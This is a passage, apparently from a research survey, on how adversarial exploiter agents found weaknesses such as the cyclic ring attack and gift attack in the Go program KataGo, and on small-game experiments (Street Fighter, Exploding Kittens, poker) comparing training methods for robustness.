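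The aid was to start some self-play games from positions in the pattern. Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run* describes how KataGo's developers applied the method to a single hard Go problem. They gave the program starting positions but never the move people thought was best, so it had to find the best move by playing.

KataGo's developers also made later positions exponentially less likely to be chosen as starting points, so that each turn came up about equally often. Without this, most games would have started late, because the number of positions grows with each turn. For example, if every position branches into two at each turn for ten turns, there are 2 positions after the first turn and 1,024 after the tenth, out of 2,046 in total. A program that picked among them uniformly at random would start about half its games at the very end, with almost nothing left to play.

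This seems to have been enough for the flying dagger. In a 2023 comment on the blog post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of Wang's team wrote that people could no longer use the pattern to beat KataGo consistently.

The weakness then apparently reappeared in a different program. Tseng and colleagues, working with the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, trained their own Go network for an experiment described below. Their training method was close to KataGo's but left out the hand-made positions. They hired the professional Ryan Li to play the network twice. *Vision transformer*, a web page from the same project, reports that Li opened the first game with the flying dagger, gained an early advantage and won. He agreed to avoid the pattern in the rematch, and the network won.

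This suggests that the hand-made positions had been useful, though it is only one loss. The test network may have played the opening badly because it had trained far less overall than KataGo, for 563 *GPU-days* (days of computing on one V100 graphics chip) compared with more than 20,000.

### An opponent that trained only against KataGo

Wang and colleagues searched KataGo for unknown weaknesses. They trained an exploiter against a frozen copy of KataGo, whereas the exploiters in AlphaStar's league faced main agents that kept learning. The exploiter could run KataGo's network on any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

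Training worked like this:

1. The exploiter started with a random network, so that it wouldn't simply become another strong Go player.
2. It played full games against KataGo and learned only from its own moves, since it was supposed to beat KataGo and not to imitate it.
3. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.
4. It first faced an early, weaker version of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, the researchers moved it on to a later version, and eventually to versions that searched more.

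The last step dealt with the problem that Timbers and colleagues suspected in their chess experiment, which is that an attacker has nothing to learn from if it never wins. KataGo's training method also helped because it teaches networks to predict things like who will own each point on the board, so they can learn even from lost games.

The first exploiter won by getting KataGo to pass too early. It took one corner of the board and scattered a few stones around the rest, where KataGo was far ahead. When KataGo passed, the exploiter passed too, which ended the game. As in the attack that Timbers and colleagues found, the computer scoring did not remove the exploiter's doomed stones, so KataGo got no points for the area around them and lost. The exploiter won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search after 20 GPU-days of training, about 0.13% of what KataGo had used.

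The researchers easily fixed this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result. The rule left KataGo about as strong as before, and the exploiter lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. Hard-coded restrictions tended to create gaps in Dota 2, but this one closed a gap completely because the exploit depended on a single action that KataGo could safely postpone.

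### The cyclic attack

The researchers then trained a second exploiter against the patched KataGo. The training took 2,223 GPU-days, which they estimated to be about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, and the exploiter found a much more serious weakness.

The exploiter first builds a small group, and KataGo surrounds it with stones that join into a ring. The exploiter meanwhile surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo doesn't respond until the ring can no longer be saved. The exploiter then captures the whole ring, which is usually enough to decide the game. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often doesn't detect the danger until one move before the capture.

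| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Exploiter's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

(KataGo had the new passing rule only in the first two tests. Without the rule, the exploiter won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, so it wasn't relying on any odd behaviour that the rule caused.)

More search helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games at ten million visits per move, which can take over an hour on a powerful home computer. The exploiter used only 600 visits, and more search didn't improve its results.

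Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the exploiter's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Others later used the attack against several more top Go programs.

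One commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* questioned whether this kind of test is fair. If you could query a simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times to find a winning line, the commenter wrote, it would be borderline to say you had beaten him. Human champions don't have to play without adapting against an opponent who has had unlimited practice. But Pelrine needed only game records to learn the attack, and the exploiter also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two programs it had never trained against. Those rates are low, but amateurs beat this exploiter, so it should have had no chance against programs that strong.

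As far as the researchers know, professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for years without discovering the attack. Ordinary public use, even by thousands of skilled players, was therefore a poor way to find this exploit.

### Why a ring looks safer than it is

Under the same blog post, Wu offered an explanation based on how KataGo's network processes the board. KataGo used a *convolutional network*, which works in layers. In each layer, a point can pass information only to adjacent points, so information from the far end of a group travels just one stone per layer.

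Here is a ring in the middle of a larger board. X is Black (KataGo), O is White and + is an empty point. White's outer stones are safe.

```
O O O O + O O O O
O X X X X X X X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X O + O + O X O
O X O + O + O X O
O X O + O + O X O
O X O O O O O X O
O X X X X X X X O
O O O O + O O O O
```

White's inner group has two eyes, so Black can't capture it. The black ring has 24 stones and only two liberties, at the top and the bottom. White can fill both and capture the whole ring.

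Suppose the network counts liberties by passing a running total from stone to stone and adding each stone's own liberties. In an open chain of stones, the count stops at the last stone. A ring has no last stone, so the network continues around it and counts the same liberties twice.

| Steps | Total for an open chain of 24 stones with two liberties | Total for the ring |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 2 | 2 |
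| 48 | 2 | 4 |
| 72 | 2 | 6 |

A group with six liberties usually has time to escape or to capture something, so a network that counted this way would not respond urgently. To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already included, which is harder to learn.

Self-play gave KataGo little reason to learn the harder method. Wu estimated that large rings in danger of capture occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. In professional play, one appears every few years and usually makes the Go news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are extremely common, and KataGo handles them well.

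Wu had some evidence for this explanation. When he edited misjudged positions to break the ring but kept their other important features, KataGo judged them correctly. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on two boards that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete on one and open on the other. The activity was similar until layer 26, where a few parts of the network responded very differently. Neither result proves that the network double-counts liberties, and Wu was only a little over 70% confident in the general idea.

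KataGo's search would reveal the capture if it looked far enough ahead, but the same network guides the search and doesn't direct it there. The exploiter also gives its surrounding groups plenty of liberties, as *Positional adversarial training*, another of the project's web pages, points out. KataGo may therefore have to look further ahead to discover, while it can still escape another way, that it won't be able to capture those groups.

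### The first fix

In December 2022, Wu applied the flying dagger remedy again by starting 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was already under way. He later added other ring positions that online players had found, which raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Within two months, KataGo's evaluations of many of these positions had changed greatly.

By May 2023, the original exploiter rarely beat KataGo. *Early adversarial training* reports that KataGo won 94.1% of 2,000 games against it without any search, and Wang and colleagues found that KataGo won all 50 games with just 32 visits.

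The exploiter then trained for another 1,155 GPU-days against the updated networks. It started winning again, taking 47% of its games when KataGo used 4,096 visits and 7 out of 40 when KataGo used 100,000. It still won by capturing a ring, but now built the ring in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

So KataGo had learned to deal with the rings it had trained on, and perhaps some similar ones, but it hadn't learned the general rule a beginner would learn from a single example.

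### More positions, and a new exploit

Tseng and colleagues tested whether a better defence could make a Go program robust. They began with KataGo, which continued to train on ring positions throughout 2023 and 2024.

The researchers first trained an exploiter against the December 2023 network, starting from an early stage of Wang's training run, before it had produced the ring attack. They hoped this would lead to a different kind of exploit, and it did. The new exploiter won 91% of games when KataGo used 512 visits, though they considered 64 enough for superhuman play. Training it took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

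They call this the *gift attack*, because KataGo gives away two stones for no good reason. It depends on the *superko* rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position of the board. FAR.AI's account in *Beyond the Board* (2024) explains the sequence:

1. The exploiter has a group that should be dead, next to a point where KataGo can add a stone to one of its own.
2. KataGo plays there, which makes a pair of stones that the exploiter can capture.
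3. The exploiter captures both.
4. KataGo wants to capture one stone back, but that would repeat an earlier position, so the rule forbids it.
5. The exploiter uses the extra move to make its dead group safe.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a game in which KataGo estimated by move 24 that it had a 98% chance of winning. It began offering stones at move 206, when this was still harmless. At move 344 an offer revived a large dead group, and at move 366 the same thing happened on the other side of the board, which lost KataGo the game.

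The mistake is strange because KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. The offer wouldn't have gained anything even if KataGo had been allowed to recapture. The network's predictions in these positions hardly depend on which version of the rule applies, so it probably never learned that the rule can matter there.

The gift attack gets weaker as KataGo searches more. Pelrine managed to copy it only when KataGo used a single visit, and several attempts at 256 and 512 visits failed. He could set up the right shapes, but KataGo didn't offer the stones.

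Attacks using rings of stones also still worked. The table shows results for this cyclic attack against four versions of KataGo. Both exploiters used against the two later networks started from the exploiter trained in 2023, and their GPU-day figures include only the additional training.

| KataGo network | Time spent practising rings | Exploiter's additional training | Win rate at 4,096 visits | Win rate with more search |
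|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | 2,223 GPU-days, from scratch | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 1,155 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 1,098 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 293 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |

Between the last two rows, Wu added positions from both the gift attack and the December cyclic attack. The new exploiter responded by building larger, longer rings. Including the training it inherited, it used about 9% as much compute as KataGo's training.

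### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions only cover what someone has thought of. For their second defence, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo against new exploiters instead. They took the June 2022 KataGo and trained it to beat the original cyclic exploiter, then trained the exploiter to beat the improved KataGo, and so on for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest exploiter, a far larger share than Wu had used, and the rest against itself.

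Each version of KataGo quickly learned to beat the exploiter it trained against, winning over 95% of games with 256 visits. The final version could also beat all the exploiters from earlier rounds. But its win rate rarely reached 100% against any of them, even though they played very poor Go.

The researchers then trained the exploiter for one last, longer round. It beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and in 42% at 65,536. Across all rounds, training the exploiter took 26% as much compute as training the defended program.

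An exploiter that hadn't taken part in the nine rounds was a better test, so the researchers trained one from the same early, ring-free starting point that had produced the gift attack. It still discovered rings, long ones with many stones that KataGo could have captured on its next move. This exploiter won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defended program, and more training didn't seem to help it. A third exploiter, which started from the original cyclic one, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also had little success against deeper search.

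The nine rounds partially protected KataGo. At 256 visits, the new exploiter learned to beat the defended program with less training than the original exploiter had needed against the undefended one. At 4,096 visits, the new exploiter hardly ever won, although the original had overwhelmed the undefended program.

This protection made KataGo weaker at ordinary play. The version from before the nine rounds beat the final version in 66% of ordinary games when both used 4,096 visits. Wu had used a much smaller share of special games partly to avoid weakening ordinary play.

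Training the exploiters also took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues think a program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks, but someone would first have to find a way to produce them with much less computing.

### A different kind of network

The third defence tested Wu's explanation. If KataGo misjudges rings because information in its network can travel only between neighbouring points, a network without that limit might not make the same mistake. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a *vision transformer*, a network in which distant parts of the board can exchange information directly. This was the program that lost to the flying dagger.

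The transformer network reached about the level of the best human players with 32,768 visits. But the original cyclic exploiter, which had not been trained against a transformer, beat it in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the exploiter won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the network with a ring. The network misjudged rings even on an 11×11 board, where information has much less distance to cross.

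Convolutional networks are therefore not the only ones with this weakness. The researchers suspect that self-play is the cause, since an agent that only plays against itself is unlikely to explore unusual shapes. This fits the other half of Wu's explanation, the shortage of rings in training, which applies to any kind of network. Convolution could still make the problem worse. When someone asked Wu in 2023 whether a transformer would do better, he said he had no idea.

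*ResTNet* (2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. In a test based on 24 games with ring patterns, the cyclic exploiter's success rate fell from 70.44% to 23.91%. But that exploiter had not trained against the new network, and Wu's first fix had also looked effective until Wang and colleagues retrained their exploiter.

### Is the exploit getting more expensive, or just moving?

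Each fix may make the next exploit harder to find. The pass attack took 20 GPU-days and the cyclic attack over 2,000. Wang and colleagues found that their exploiter improved more slowly against a KataGo that had practised rings, and they thought that with much more practice the program might take too much compute to exploit. The nine-round experiment also suggests that fixes make exploits harder to find when KataGo searches deeply.

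The other possibility is that the weakness only moves. Every cyclic exploiter captures a ring, but the ring's location, size and contents vary. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the versions about equally easily. A commenter under *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* imagined a network that learns to defend against rings in one corner, then loses to one in the next corner, and keeps cycling through all four forever.

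The nine-round experiment does not exactly match a rock-paper-scissors cycle, because the final KataGo could still beat all the earlier exploiters. It kept what it had learned about each kind of ring and failed on the next kind, whereas an agent in such a cycle forgets old lessons.

For KataGo's official networks up to May 2024, the second reading fits better. Successive exploiters needed less additional training, whereas they should have needed more if the fixes had been making KataGo harder to exploit. The last exploiter also did better against deep search than the two before it. Part of the reason may be that the researchers had become better at training exploiters, since they increased the difficulty in larger steps for the last one than for the one before it, but a real opponent would also improve with experience. The KataGo networks also differed in design.

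Pelrine's attempts also suggest the attack had become easier. He needed more than 20 tries to beat the December 2023 network at 512 visits with the technique its exploiter had found. He beat the same network at 4,096 visits after two failures when he used the larger rings from the May 2024 attack.

Tseng and colleagues ask whether a program loses through blunders that a person of ordinary skill would avoid. By that standard, KataGo had made no progress, because an amateur can defend against any of these attacks practically every time and none of the three defences produced a program that could.

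After each fix to KataGo, researchers looked for a new version of the exploit and found one. The developers of the one-on-one Dota 2 bot also added a missing situation to training after Pajkatt's win, but they tested their fix much less thoroughly, so nobody knows whether a slightly different use of the wand would have beaten the bot again.

### KataGo in 2025 and 2026

KataGo has become much stronger in ordinary play since these tests. Its training page lists two powerful new networks from March and April 2026, which outside contributors trained with support from the company ZhiziGo. That summer, the KataGo project released networks based on transformers. AI Sensei, a website that analyses people's Go games, reports in *Transformers are here* that these networks misread complicated fights less often at the same speed.

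No one appears to have published a newly trained attack on any of these networks, so it is unclear whether they are harder to exploit. KataGo's ratings don't settle this, because they come from games between its own networks, which are unlikely to attack each other by building rings. The new networks may well have benefited from years of practice positions, since the March network trained mostly on KataGo's public games. The 2024 test network did badly, so the switch to transformers is not much reassurance by itself.

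In July 2026, the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, won a three-game match against KataGo 2–1. His win does not by itself suggest another exploit, because he started every game with a two-stone handicap, with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move. 信報's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026) reports that he began the deciding game 18.5 points ahead, with an estimated 99% chance of winning. KataGo had won the first game despite the handicap.

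The time limits favoured Shin as well. According to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), he had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and couldn't compute during his turns.

Shin won by protecting his lead. In the second game he chose the flying dagger because the large pattern would settle much of the board early and leave KataGo less room to catch up. He later said that the opening had gone to plan but that he had thought he was losing in the middle of the game. He won by 4.5 points, then took the third game by 11.5 without any major fighting. Shin, the best player in the world, still lost once playing normally with a two-stone handicap in his favor, while Pelrine had used a ring to beat a KataGo bot after giving it nine stones.

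## Small-game experiments on which training opponents leave fewer gaps

Researchers can rarely tell from the large projects which change closed a gap, because developers often made many changes at once, as Sony AI did between Sophy's two races. In a small game, researchers can train an agent many times with different practice opponents, keep everything else the same, and look for exploits in each version. In the smallest games, a computer can calculate the best response to an agent exactly, so researchers don't need to search for exploits.

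### Street Fighter: better ratings, similar weaknesses

*FightLadder* (2024) introduced a set of fighting games for comparing self-play methods. Ding's 2026 Princeton doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning*, includes the same experiments. In the main test, both players control the character Ryu in Street Fighter II. The agents see the screen as a person would, and separate agents play the left and right sides.

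The researchers first trained an agent against the game's hardest built-in opponent. They then continued its training in five ways:

- **Independent learning:** each side practises only against the other side's current version.
- **Two-speed learning:** the same, except that one side learns much more slowly.
- **Fictitious self-play:** each side practises against the other's past versions, all equally often.
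- **Policy-space response oracles (PSRO):** each side practises against past versions in the proportions that would form a Nash equilibrium among them.
- **League training:** AlphaStar's method, with main agents and exploiters.

Finally, they froze the highest-rated agents from each method and trained a new exploiter against each one until the exploiter stopped improving. The ± figures give the variation over three runs.

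| Training | Million steps (left / right) | Best rating (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate against left agent | Exploiter's win rate against right agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | – | – | 99% ± 2 | 99% ± 1 |
| Independent | 46 / 46 | 1,082 / 1,164 | 96% ± 3 | 91% ± 3 |
| Two-speed | 51 / 46 | 1,080 / 919 | 96% ± 2 | 90% ± 5 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1,079 / 1,150 | 100% ± 0 | 95% ± 1 |
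| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1,262 / 1,517 | 97% ± 2 | 88% ± 5 |
| League | 647 / 630 | 1,682 / 1,503 | 94% ± 5 | 94% ± 0 |

An unexploitable agent would hold every opponent to a win rate of at most 50%. With 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss, an opponent's 94% win rate means the agent's exploitability is at least 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88, close to the 1.0 of someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors.

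Ding concludes that training against another learner makes agents more robust than training against the built-in opponent. The table supports this only weakly. League training took about 14 times as many steps as independent learning, yet the exploiters' average win rate over the two sides was almost identical, at 94% and 93.5%.

The ratings were much further apart. By the usual formula, the league's left agent should beat independent learning's right agent in

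1 / (1 + 10^(−(1,682 − 1,164)/400)) ≈ 95%

of games. Anyone who saw only the ratings would think that the league had removed most of the weaknesses. It may have made them harder to find, since the table gives the exploiters' final win rates and not how much practice they needed. These also weren't very strong agents. The built-in opponent had ratings of 1,395 and 1,541, and only the league's left agent beat the rating for its side.

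People also tried to beat the agents. The agents responded sensibly in some ways, such as defending when a person attacked, but a player who stayed defensive and timed low kicks well could beat them "rather consistently". The researchers don't report how many games were played. One possible reason for the weakness is that the training reward for Street Fighter II counted damage dealt three times as heavily as damage taken. Agents trained with that reward would tend to attack, so they may rarely have practised against an opponent who waited.

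In an earlier chapter, Ding ran similar tests on six simpler video games. In five of them, exploiters failed to beat the best agents trained with Nash-DQN, a method that calculates an equilibrium between the two players' possible actions at every step. In Boxing, Nash-DQN agents walked up to the opponent and fought. Ordinary self-play sometimes produced a Boxing agent that hid in a corner, where an average opponent might never find it, but an exploiter learned to reach it and outscored it by about 99 points.

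In Boxing, the exploiter lost to Nash-DQN by about 90 points, though it could have broken even by copying its opponent's strategy. The exploiter must have learned badly, so the result doesn't show how exploitable the agent is. With five times as much training, exploiters did better against the method's agents in the basketball game Double Dunk, but the agents in the other four retested games remained hard to beat.

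### Plain self-play can do as well as a population

In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) found that PSRO and three other specialised methods failed to outperform well-tuned plain self-play over 7,000 training runs. Researchers have often assumed that plain self-play fails in games with hidden information, and that agents in these games need to practise against a mixture of past strategies. The study used five games, including versions of noughts and crosses and Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games contain millions of distinct decision situations, but the researchers wrote programs that calculate exact exploitability in under two minutes.

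How an agent chooses its moves may explain part of this. Some learning algorithms always pick the action with the highest estimated value, so they can't learn to play rock, paper and scissors equally often. The plain methods that did well can learn such a mixture, and their training rewards varied choices. Rudolph and colleagues suspect that earlier studies set this reward too low, which would have made plain self-play look worse than it was.

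### Alpha-Kitten: strong against strangers, weak among its peers

In the card game Exploding Kittens, a player who draws the Exploding Kitten loses unless they have a Defuse card. In *ALPHA-KITTEN*, Ananda Kumar (2026) used five recipes to train agents for a two-player version. In four of them, the agent first learned to copy a set of teachers. In all five, the agent played 1.25 million games against a pool of fixed opponents and frozen copies of itself. A new copy joined every 10,000 games, so the pool held about 125 copies by the end.

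| Recipe | Teachers | Fixed opponents in the pool |
|---|---|---|
| A | Five agents trained with different algorithms, and a rule-based bot | 30 |
| A-plus | Same as A | Same 30, with a minimum share of games |
| B-grpo | Six versions of an agent trained with the algorithm GRPO | 26, all trained with GRPO |
| B-ppo | Six versions of an agent trained with the algorithm PPO | 26, all trained with PPO |
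| D | None | A player that moves at random |

A single setting separates A from A-plus. In A, the program always picks opponents from the whole pool. In A-plus, it has a 40% chance of restricting the choice to fixed opponents, and otherwise picks from the whole pool. If 30% of those unrestricted picks are fixed opponents anyway, their total share is

0.40 + (0.60 × 0.30) = 58%.

That is close to the 58% to 60% that Ananda Kumar measured near the end of A-plus's training. The share for B-grpo was about 30%. There is no measurement for A.

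The 20 highest-rated agents then met in a playoff, with 2,000 games per pair. They also played the random player, the rule-based bot and two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Gemma-4-31B.

| Recipe | Agents in playoff | Average place out of 20 | Wins against language models | Wins against random player | Wins against rule-based bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-grpo | 9 | 5.4 | 88.4% | 89.6% | 93.2% |
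| D | 2 | 10.0 | 87.6% | 90.2% | 94.8% |
| A | 5 | 14.0 | 85.2% | 89.7% | 95.4% |
| A-plus | 3 | 17.7 | 92.7% | 93.9% | 97.3% |
| B-ppo | 1 | 18.0 | 87.0% | 85.9% | 91.0% |

A-plus did best against every outsider, but its three agents finished 16th, 17th and 20th in the playoff. Ananda Kumar suggests that an agent that mostly plays its own copies learns to beat strong players who think alike, which is who it meets in a playoff. Fixed opponents play in more varied ways, which prepares an agent for strangers but leaves less time to train against strong rivals. Nobody has tested this explanation, for example by trying several minimum shares.

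Two of the outsiders, the rule-based bot and the random player, were also among the fixed opponents in training, so A-plus had probably practised against them more than A had. The language models were new to both agents, but they weren't good players. Qwen won exactly half its games against the random player, and both models seldom used one of the strongest moves in the game, which passes an attack back with two extra turns. A-plus was therefore better at beating weak, unfamiliar opponents. Nobody trained an exploiter against any of these agents, so A-plus could be just as exploitable as the others.

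An agent's league results did little to predict how well it would do against the language models. Across all 20 agents, the correlation between playoff place and place against the language models was −0.12, close to zero. The playoff champion, a B-grpo agent, won 92.2% of its games against the language models, about the same as A-plus, but the runner-up won only 86.5%. One of A's agents had won the most games in an earlier tournament of 50 agents, and it won 86.0% against the language models, placing 17th out of 20.

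Even within the league, no agent was clearly the best. A's top agent came second in the playoff by games won but ninth by opponents beaten, because it won eight matches by wide margins and narrowly lost eleven. Among the top 20 agents in the 50-agent tournament, 15% of all possible groups of three formed a circle, where the first agent beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. If every match were a coin toss, the figure would be 25%. Many matches were close, so some of the circles may be due to luck, but the lower-rated agent clearly won in 26 of the 190 pairs.

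A developer who expects an agent to face unfamiliar opponents should therefore keep some opponents out of training and test several good candidates against them, including some that did poorly in the league. Even the playoff admitted only agents with high league ratings, so a stricter cut-off might have excluded A-plus before it played a language model.

Ananda Kumar lists several limitations. Every run used the same random seed, so each comparison between recipes is a single observation. Some recipes had very few agents in the playoff. The first player won 63.4% of games in the 50-agent tournament, but the learner always moved first in training, so the agents never practised moving second. The comparison between A and B-grpo changes both the teachers and the opponents, so it can't show which mattered.

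### Learning to exploit flawed players

AlphaExploitem is a poker agent that tries to win more from weak opponents than an equilibrium player would. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, gave it a network that reads the earlier hands against the same opponent. It practised against three groups:

- a league of its best past versions;
- a wider collection of past versions, some of them probably flawed;
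- hand-written players with obvious faults, such as a "maniac" that raises 95% of the time and a "calling station" that never raises or folds.

The table gives average winnings in Leduc poker, in big blinds per hand.

| Player | Against flawed players from training | Against other flawed players |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaExploitem | 1.10 | 1.16 |
| AlphaExploitem without access to earlier hands | 0.54 | 0.52 |
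| Equilibrium player | 0.41 | 0.53 |

About half of the agent's winnings came from reading the opponent's earlier hands. The agent did just as well against players it hadn't trained on, although many were variations on familiar types, such as a slightly less aggressive version of the "maniac".

It isn't known whether this made AlphaExploitem easier to exploit. Murgoci and colleagues matched it against an equilibrium player, and it nearly broke even. But a match like that can miss large weaknesses, and they didn't train an exploiter against the agent.

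AlphaExploitem may have a new weakness, because an agent that departs from equilibrium to punish mistakes can become exploitable itself. For example, an opponent could fold often to encourage AlphaExploitem to bluff, then stop folding. The closest test used an opponent in Kuhn poker, a three-card game, that switched between wild and timid play every 50 hands but wasn't designed to mislead the agent. Training against past versions of itself that could also use information from earlier hands may have given AlphaExploitem some protection.

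### When permitted moves disappear

An agent could also be vulnerable because its policy depends on the exact rules it trained under. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, trained a second program to make an agent lose by removing one of its legal moves at selected decisions. The opponent kept all its moves. These are the results for one type of agent in Leduc poker:

| When the moves were missing | Average result per hand |
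|---|---|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the test | −0.58 |
| In further training and the test | −2.65 |
| Throughout a new training run and the test | −2.71 |

The agent did much worse after practice under the new rules, perhaps because its opponents had time to learn how to use the missing moves against it. The fall from +0.05 to −0.58 could suggest that the policy fitted the old rules too closely, but if that were the main problem, the practice should have helped.

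The new rules were also very unfair. In Kuhn poker, the program learned to make the agent call a bet with the lowest card and fold to a bet with the highest, a position that no amount of training could make good. The study is therefore better evidence of how much losing important choices hurts an agent than of how tightly a policy fits its rules.

A simple chase game on a 5×5 grid shows how well an agent can adapt to a consistent restriction. One player tries to reach a goal while the other tries to catch it. Permanently removing the first player's "up" move barely changed the average score (0.71 compared with 0.70), because the agent trained without the move and found other routes. Removing moves at random reduced the score to 0.04, and removing the most useful move in each position reduced it to −0.58. OpenAI Five's scripted purchases were a similar permanent restriction, and it also learned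 to play well around them.

Kujur tried two kinds of random training as a defence. Randomly withholding moves during training improved the Leduc result from −2.45 to −1.82, though the margins of error overlap. Training under a set of persistent random restrictions didn't help. Neither kind of training concentrated on the decisions where a missing move would do the most damage.

### From small games to large ones

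The smallest games can't reproduce the main cause of exploits in large ones. An agent that plays 15,000 training hands of ordinary Leduc poker encounters only about 50 decision situations, so it sees each one roughly 300 times on average. Rudolph and colleagues explain that success in such a game means playing a few familiar situations almost perfectly, whereas an agent in a large game has to play well in a vast number of situations it has never visited. Good results in Leduc, including AlphaExploitem's, are therefore weak evidence that a method would prevent a flaw like KataGo's weakness against ring-shaped groups.

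Trends in small games are also hard to extend. Kujur repeated the poker test with larger decks:

| Decision situations | Result with random removals | Result with targeted removals | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 50 | −1.17 | −2.57 | 2.2 |
| 389 | −0.60 | −2.74 | 4.6 |
| 1,496 | −0.68 | −3.19 | 4.7 |
| 5,531 | −0.63 | −3.00 | 4.8 |

The advantage of targeting seems to grow with the size of the game, but nearly all the growth occurs between the first and second games, mainly because random removals did less harm in the second. Results from four sizes aren't enough to show what would happen in full poker.

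Fan and Farina (2026), in *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, measured exploitability exactly in games more than 10,000 times the size of Leduc. Their new learning rule reduced exploitability by more than 15% compared with well-tuned alternatives and used about 5% more computation. Exact measurement wasn't possible in their largest games, so they compared agents in direct matches, which have the same problems as Alpha-Kitten's playoff.

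The ranking of training methods may not carry over either. League training did little to reduce exploitability in Street Fighter, but those agents trained on one server and had no recorded human games to learn from. AlphaStar had human games and far more computing power, and its exploiters did help.

The testing method transfers more easily than the results. Researchers tested KataGo in much the same way as the Street Fighter agents. The main obstacle is the resources needed to train an exploiter against such a strong program.
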